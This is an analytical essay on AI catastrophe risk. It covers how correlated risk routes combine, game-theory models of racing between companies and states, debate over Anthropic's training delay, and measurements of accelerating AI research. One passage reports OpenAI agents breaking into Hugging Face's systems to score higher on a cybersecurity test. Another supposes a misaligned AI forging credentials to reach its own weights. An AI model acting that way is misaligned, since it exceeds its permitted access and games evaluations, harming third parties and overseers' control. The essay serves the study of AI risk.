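Learning about a shared driver can therefore raise or lower a forecaster's estimate. In this model, one forecaster might have given each route 10%, having already allowed for everything that might go wrong. Her only mistake was to treat the routes as independent, so she should lower her total from 34% to 26%. Another might have given each route 2% because he pictured a fairly calm world. Adding the bad state he left out raises each route to 10% and his total from just under 8% to 26%.

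Learning that existential risks share a cause can be good news for one forecaster and bad news for another. Ord regards positive correlation between these risks as mildly good news, which is right for a forecaster whose estimates already include the common causes. It doesn't follow that the common causes themselves are good news. A shared cause justifies lowering the combined estimate for a list of AI risks only if the estimate for each risk already took that cause into account.

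In the same model, guaranteeing the good state would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe from 26% to just under 8%. Eliminating one route completely, without changing the driver, would lower it only to about 22%. Removing that route would lower the chance by 7 points if the routes were independent, but lowers it by only 4 here because the other routes often cause catastrophe in the same futures. This is a reason to work on drivers, but not a decisive one, because the model doesn't include how difficult or expensive each remedy would be. Screening orders for dangerous DNA may be far easier than ending the rivalry between two great powers.

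### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

For two routes, their probabilities and the correlation between them determine the chance of at least one catastrophe. With three or more routes, the individual probabilities and pairwise correlations are no longer enough, so four probabilities and six correlations do not determine that chance for four routes.

Toss two fair coins. Event A is heads on the first coin and event B is heads on the second. Event C has two versions. In one, C happens if the coins differ, and in the other, C happens if they match.

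| First coin, second coin | What happens if C means "differ" | What happens if C means "match" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | A and B | A, B and C |
| Heads, tails | A and C | A |
| Tails, heads | B and C | B |
| Tails, tails | Nothing | C |

In both versions, each event has a probability of 50% and any two occur together 25% of the time, as independent events would, so no pair is correlated. But the chance of at least one event is 75% in the first version and 100% in the second. If the three events were fully independent, it would be 87.5%.

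Positive correlation between every pair of events doesn't determine whether the chance of at least one is higher or lower than under independence. Li constructs two cases with three events at 50% each, in which every pair has the same correlation of 0.08. The chance of at least one event is 73% in one case and 96% in the other, compared with 87.5% if the events were independent.

Li proved that a stronger condition, *association*, guarantees that the chance of at least one event is no higher than it would be if the events were independent. Events are associated if any two quantities that never fall when more of the events occur are never negatively correlated with each other. The common-cause models above meet this condition because the bad state raises the chance of every route. The condition may not hold when a driver raises the chance of one route and lowers the chance of another.

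The problem also occurs in the example with four routes. In the shared-shock model, the correlation between any two routes is 0.47. A common-cause model can produce the same correlation if the driver has a 15% chance of being bad, and each route has a chance of about 59% when the driver is bad and 1.3% when it is not. Each route's overall probability is still 10%, but the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 19% in this model and 23.5% in the shared-shock model.

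The gap comes from how the overlaps are distributed across futures. A future in which all four routes lead to catastrophe contains six overlapping pairs but only three redundant catastrophes, since one would have been enough. Three futures with two catastrophes each also contain three redundant ones, but only three overlapping pairs. The shock puts most of its overlap into futures where all four happen together, so the same pairwise correlation reduces the chance of at least one catastrophe by less.

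Knowing how often pairs of routes overlap can still narrow the range. In the moderate common-cause model, any two routes overlap with probability 2.92%, so subtracting the overlaps of all six pairs from the sum of 40% gives 22.5%. This is a lower limit, because it subtracts too much wherever three or more routes coincide. As Li points out, people can easily mistake it for an upper limit. If three routes at 10% always occurred together, the same subtraction would give 30% − 30% = 0%, although the true figure is 10%.

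To get an upper limit, we can list the four routes in order and count each one after the first only in futures where the route just before it does not strike. The first route adds 10% and each of the other three adds 10% − 2.92%, so the total is 40% − 3 × 2.92%, or 31.2%. This can be too high but never too low, because some futures may still be counted twice, such as those where the first and third routes strike but the second doesn't. Knowing the exact probability of every pair would therefore place the chance of at least one catastrophe between 22.5% and 31.2%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how often three or four routes strike together, or having a believable model of what causes them.

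### When dependence makes little difference

If every probability is very small, independent routes almost never coincide, so their probabilities can safely be added. Four independent routes at 0.1% each give a 0.3994% chance of at least one catastrophe, very close to their sum of 0.4%. Ord notes in an appendix to *The Precipice* that the surprising effects of combining risks fade when all the risks are very small.

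A common cause can also have little effect on the total when each route is unlikely. Suppose each route has a 0.34% chance in the driver's bad state and a 0.02% chance in its good one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 0.398%, almost the same as under independence. In the moderate model above, where the chances were 34% and 2%, the same 17-fold difference cut the total by about a quarter. It has almost no effect here because two routes rarely lead to catastrophe in the same future, even in the bad state.

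By contrast, if half of each route's 0.1% comes from a shared shock that triggers all four, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 0.25%. This change is tiny in percentage points but large in proportion, which can still matter when the possible loss is civilisation. The routes must therefore be unlikely to occur together when something goes wrong, as well as improbable overall.

Dependence also matters little if one route is much more probable than the rest. The gap between the upper and lower limits equals the sum of the other routes' probabilities, provided the total for all routes doesn't exceed 100%. If misalignment has a 30% chance and each of the other three routes has 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe must lie between 30% and 33%, whatever the correlations. If the chance of catastrophe from misalignment alone is above 90%, as Soares estimated, the other routes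 can add less than ten percentage points, however they are correlated.

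## Racing between companies and between states

Racing pressure is the incentive to give up caution to stay ahead of a rival. It can sway even a developer who understands the danger. Each developer controls only its own caution, so holding back alone may just let a less careful developer take the lead. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when this happens and how bad it can get.

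### Skimping on safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

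Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at:

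s = µ / (en)

If this value is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Below 1, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves the level of safety each team chooses. A larger µ makes the race safer because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

If every team knows every team's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (delta), the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's. When the leader's safety is s and the enmity between teams is e, the runner-up can get an expected payoff of at most s − Δ by overtaking, compared with s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. The runner-up does better by overtaking only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety equals its lead, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts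 a 70% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
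| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Adding teams can lower the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

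The model assumes a single finish line, one winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, so its percentages are not forecasts. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so it fits misalignment best and leaves out a war that breaks out before anyone finishes.

### When holding back pays

The usual argument for states to race is that the winner would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this at first, then revise the payoffs in stages. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and each number is one country's payoff.

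| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, a country does better by racing, so both race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced. Adding the dangers of a race makes the outcome worse without changing either country's incentives, so warnings about them may not stop a race.

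In the third row, the prize for winning is smaller, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that trains it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it has only stopped being strictly dominant. Racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a government that fears its rival might race would still race.

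The argument therefore depends mostly on the last row. If both countries can gain more by cooperating than either could by racing alone, the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which each should hold back if it expects the other to. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the exact threshold isn't significant, but any game with this order has a threshold. Mutual inspections would help a country become confident enough in its rival to reach the threshold, and penalties for cheating would lower it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough.

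Competitive pressure can make developers less cautious even if no country is racing to AGI. A company that shortens its tests to keep customers has given up caution, whether or not it is thinking about AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that countries were not yet racing to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers published many frontier models for anyone to download. But their definition of racing is demanding, because it counts a country as racing only if getting to AGI first is the main motive for what it does about AI.

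The objection is therefore stronger for states than for companies. It also gives states a reason not to start racing, because a government that does so gives its rival evidence that restraint is hopeless. A government that wrongly believes a race is under way can cause one by acting on that belief.

### How racing reaches each route

Racing also makes safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model from Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range of systems it knows how to make safe. Safety research extends that range, capability research pushes towards its edge, and tests show how close the edge is. If the tests show that the next system lies beyond the edge, the warning is of little use unless the developer can stop.

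This matters because much safety research consists of tests and forecasts. Even methods for limiting the harm from a misaligned system work only up to some level of capability. Speed is also a problem in itself, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to do some of the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, partly agrees. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. But he thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models. On this view, delay helps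 most once models are advanced enough to study but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Laws and treaties differ from safety research in this respect, because better models do little to speed up legislatures.

Racing directly raises the risk of **misalignment**, because a company in a hurry tests less and is less willing to act on a bad result. It also raises the risk of **misuse**, because the company may release a model before it has working safeguards against helping people make weapons. The company may also neglect security, and anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the company's monitoring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level requires withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching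 four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

A race between states can also lead to **multipolar conflict**. A preventive attack is especially plausible if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. Armed forces under the same pressure may adopt AI that speeds up decisions, leaving less time to notice a mistake or use a hotline. Competition also contributes to **gradual erosion** by pushing firms to automate decisions they would otherwise have left to people.

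It matters whether companies or states are racing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four risks under several possible futures, including one where lightly regulated companies race and one where the American government runs a single national project to get ahead of other countries.

| Risk | Companies race | National project races | Internationally agreed halt |
|---|---|---|---|
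| Loss of control | High | High | Low |
| Misuse | High | Low | Low |
| War | Medium | High | Low |
| Harmful lock-in | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, but the pattern is plausible. A national project could keep dangerous models away from terrorists while alarming other governments, so moving the race from companies to a state would lower one risk and raise another. The low rating for misuse also covers less than misuse does in the four-route scheme. Barnett and Scher count a stable authoritarian regime as lock-in, whereas the four-route scheme counts a government's use of AI to seize lasting power as misuse. They rate the danger of losing control as high in both races, which suggests that changing who is racing does little to reduce the risk of misalignment.

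### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had committed to pausing in some circumstances, whatever its rivals did. It dropped those commitments in February 2026, and critics later held the decision against it, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider deliberation that is missing, as quoted in Downes's (2026) commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

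Anthropic has instead proposed a joint slowdown. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, all the leading laboratories would have to take part, and there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether he is right, because a company that wants a joint slowdown and a company that would race regardless can both safely endorse a pause that depends on everyone else.

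On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led a declaration called the MisAnthropic Statement. The statement, reproduced in the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. The signatories did not all want the same remedy. Constantin lists among them Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to advance faster.

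The statement describes a real tension, but a company that warns about a race while taking part in it is not necessarily hypocritical. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can sincerely prefer that both sides hold back and still race. A better test of sincerity is whether a company accepts disadvantages to change the conditions of the race. Amodei made one such offer in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. He presents this as something one company can do alone. But common limits on the pace of progress need the whole industry, and some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

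OpenAI also paused its training after its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026 while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Rivals cannot tell from a pause after an accident what a company will do when nothing has gone wrong.

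### The case for a careful leader

Anthropic's broader defence is that a careful company near the front makes the whole industry safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in that practice. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that although a leader can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead also speeds up the field.

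In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, a longer lead lets the front-runner take more precautions, which gives this defence some support. But an extra team usually raises the risk, which is a reason against founding another company to join the race. The model does not settle the question because it assumes that all teams have the same values, whereas the argument for a careful leader depends on some developers caring more about safety than others.

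In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley uses rough numbers to compare Anthropic staying in the race with dropping out. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and 60% of the time if someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, staying in raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70%, so dropping out looks like the worse choice.

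But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't change how the others behave. If the added competition makes every company less careful and lowers both figures by more than ten points, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic, by racing for the lead, pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's own practices badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent.

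A cautious developer can lower the risk by staying ahead, but only if it is much more careful than its rivals, doesn't speed them up much, and later uses its lead to work on safety. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, though whether it uses its lead for safety is easier to observe.

### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to alignment and related projects. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training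 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The leader in the model makes the same kind of trade, giving up part of its head start for safety.

The effect on the whole field looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even so, the field is delayed by only about one day for every seventeen that Anthropic waits. Anthropic has postponed a training run but not its research, so it can still find improvements and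 use them in January. Its rivals can continue both training and research.

The estimate comes from a model of a process that nobody has yet seen completed, so its exact value deserves little weight. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. Amodei's case for slowing down rests on gaining an extra year or two, and at three days per delay, gaining even one year would take more than 120 delays.

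The figure of two or three days also measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared anyone is for them. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it could lower the risk of misuse even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. The same goes for better alignment of its own model. One company can therefore do a good deal about the dangers of its own systems, but in terms of the interventionist test, the delay changes that company's schedule and barely changes the race, which is the shared cause.

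A delay could still influence the race by persuading rivals that restraint is possible, but they would have to believe that the company was giving something up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that such a public deception would probably provoke a whistleblower. Evaluators with access to the company's plans could resolve these doubts more reliably.

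Standing rules may slow the field more than one-off delays. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each model that advances the frontier to research more capable ones. Lifland estimates that, if this continued throughout rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that, if this longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

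Even a rule that bound every American company could slow them only as far as the country's lead allowed without letting rivals catch up, just as a single company is limited by its own lead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He hopes to preserve that lead with export controls while seeking some coordination with China. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

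## The speed of AI capability growth

Racing is one reason AI capability grows quickly, but speed would affect the risk even if nobody were racing. Suppose two worlds reach the same level of AI capability, one in two years and the other in eight. If a government needs three years to pass a law for such systems and train inspectors to enforce it, only the slower world will have the law in force when the systems arrive. Safety tests, defences against attack and public habits also take time to develop.

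AI can shorten only some of that time. Researchers can design a vaccine faster with AI, but they still have to wait to see whether volunteers fall ill. Legislatures meet on set schedules, and a hospital can't replace all its equipment in a week.

When AI speeds up only some steps of a response to a new danger, the other steps come to limit the whole process, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a software defence and a law each take 12 months. Engineers spend six months writing the defence, and users take another six to install it. Officials spend one month drafting the law and eleven on hearings, votes and hiring. If AI makes the writing and drafting ten times faster, the defence takes 6.6 months and the law 11.1. If AI capability also starts growing twice as fast, it advances as much before the defence is in place as it used to in 13.2 months, and as much before the law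 is in place as it used to in 22.2. The defence is then only slightly further behind than before, but the law is nearly twice as far behind.

### Capability, control and response time

Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a *capability-control gap*:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential things AI systems can do at time t. C_control(t) stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. The two have no common unit, so the formula is useful for organising the question but not for measuring the gap. A single score for control could also mislead, because excellent monitoring of a public chatbot would not make up for poor security around the model's weights.

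Sienicki and Sienicki also compare two lengths of time. τ_AI (τ is the Greek letter tau) is the typical interval between important capability changes reaching deployment. τ_response is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The worrying case is:

τ_AI < τ_response

Suppose an important new model comes out every two months, and each one needs six months of work on safeguards. A single team could finish safeguards for two models a year while six came out, so its backlog would grow by four models a year. Three teams working in parallel could keep up, but each model would still spend its first six months without adequate safeguards.

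Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a timing mismatch alone does not prove controls inadequate. An existing restriction may already cover the new ability. For example, an AI system that has permission to read a company's database but not change it may need no new safeguard when its next version gets better at arithmetic. The developer can also hold back a release until the safeguards are ready. A mismatch also does not show that the gap is widening, because that depends on the size of each change too. If the safety margin was large, even a widening gap may be harmless for a while, though a gap may also have been dangerous all along without widening.

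Holding back a release helps less if the company already uses the model internally. A misaligned system that writes code and runs experiments inside a laboratory could do harm there before any customer sees it. The speed of capability growth inside companies therefore matters as well as the pace of public releases.

### Measurements of the pace

The most detailed outside study of that internal pace is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data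 on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

The main measure of capability growth is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

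METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

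Outsiders cannot check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a fair concern in a race, but the redactions also leave governments with less evidence when they decide how quickly to respond. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

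Assessing the risk from AI models takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks would bring as much progress as 32 weeks used to.

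If overall progress becomes twice as fast, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

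Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the desired gain, which means four times to double the pace of progress or nine times to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour must speed up about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

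Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, warns that the acceleration could compound, with better models speeding up work on still better ones. On a simple extrapolation, superintelligence would then arrive within a year. That extrapolation calls for caution because, if a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace, experiments and diminishing returns are already offsetting most of the gain. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the existence of a feedback loop does not determine how fast it grows.

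OpenAI's data show how uneven the help from AI is. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models.

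AI can also succeed at tasks without speeding up science. Researchers at OpenAI ran more experiments over the summer, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that they also had much more computing power. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares estimates of the longest tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts implied.

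This is a strong objection to forecasts that turn a benchmark trend directly into a date for superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because an 80% success rate is a demanding standard. If one real task in five is impossible for a model for reasons unrelated to length, the model will miss that standard however much it improves on the rest. Its success rate on longer tasks can still double, as OpenAI's did between March and October. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

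METR's finding that compute does not explain the acceleration also matters for regulation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ training operations as its threshold, so it could miss a model that becomes more capable through better algorithms. Officials also cannot detect better training methods by counting chips and data centres.

Forecasts could give institutions time to prepare for advances in AI, but most recent ones have underestimated the pace. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did about as badly as the public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were the only group to expect too much, by a small margin. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath,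 a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Todd's and Naam's results are compatible. People underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and how much money it would earn, while some forecasters overestimated how well test scores carry over to ordinary work. A government that starts drafting a law too late may have none in place when it is needed, which is worse than wasting some effort by starting too early.

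### Encryption and the time it takes to replace

Attackers may be able to break encryption much faster than its users can replace it. Encryption protects messages, payments and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so governments are moving to replacements.

A replacement can also fail suddenly. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru described an attack on SIKE, a candidate for the new American standards. Cryptographers had studied the method behind SIKE for about a decade, yet the attack could break SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Few systems depended on SIKE because it was still a candidate.

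Replacing encryption already in wide use takes far longer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the American standards, asked cryptographers to propose quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. A 2022 White House memorandum set a target of dealing with most of the quantum risk by 2035. Replacing SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data has not changed, has been no quicker. Researchers found a serious weakness in it in 2005, and in 2022 NIST told federal agencies to stop using it by the end of 2030.

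The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for when such delays become dangerous. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. There is a problem if:

x + y > z

A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once someone breaks the encryption, so the deadline for replacing encryption depends on how long the data must stay secret. If medical records must stay secret for ten years and the encryption will hold for 25, a hospital has 15 years to replace it. If a discovery cuts the 25 years to 15, the hospital has only five. An AI model might make that discovery in weeks, but the hospital's computers would be no easier to replace. Keeping the discovery secret would protect the hospital only until someone else made it, which could happen long before the replacement was finished.

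A practical break of widely used encryption would affect at least three routes to catastrophe. It would enable **misuse**, because criminals could forge the signatures on software updates and use them to attack power grids. It would also raise the risk of **multipolar conflict**, because a state that could secretly read its rival's military messages might think it could win a war, and the rival might strike first if it suspected this. A **misaligned** AI system could forge the credentials it needs to access other computers or its own weights. The effect on **gradual erosion** would be weaker, since people could lose confidence in digital records without handing any decisions to AI.

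### Faster defence and slower adoption

The main argument for speed is that AI accelerates defence too. Castryck and Decru's attack protected people by exposing the flaw in SIKE before they relied on it, and AI could help researchers find such flaws sooner. OpenAI makes a similar case for automating research, saying that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. But Fortune (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI published this argument, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of new dangers from the acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

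Whether defence gains as much as capability depends partly on how companies use their computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. It also depends on the kind of work. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, where a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. Finding a flaw in a program is often such a task, but a computer is much less able to check whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. This suggests that AI will speed up some defences sooner than it speeds up alignment.

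Another objection is that new capabilities change little until people adopt them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and a more resilient society.

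This is persuasive for most of the economy. However good the latest model is, a bank may take years to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators, which also gives lawmakers time to act. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that need wide adoption. A small group planning an attack does not have to satisfy regulators, and AI companies adopt their own models before anyone else. Slow adoption of defences, such as new encryption, can even increase the danger.

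### How speed affects each route

**Gradual erosion** depends least on the speed of capability growth. People lose influence as firms and governments hand decisions to AI, and the limits on adoption that Kapoor and colleagues describe apply to this process. Fast growth still leaves voters and courts less time to notice and reverse the change. But erosion could also happen under slow growth, since each small step might seem harmless.

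Faster progress affects **misuse** mainly by shortening the time between the first dangerous model and when many groups can build one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $360 million to train would cost $10 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. If algorithms improved twice as fast, defenders would have one year to prepare instead of two. Attackers also need materials and practical skills, which faster AI progress won't necessarily help them get sooner.

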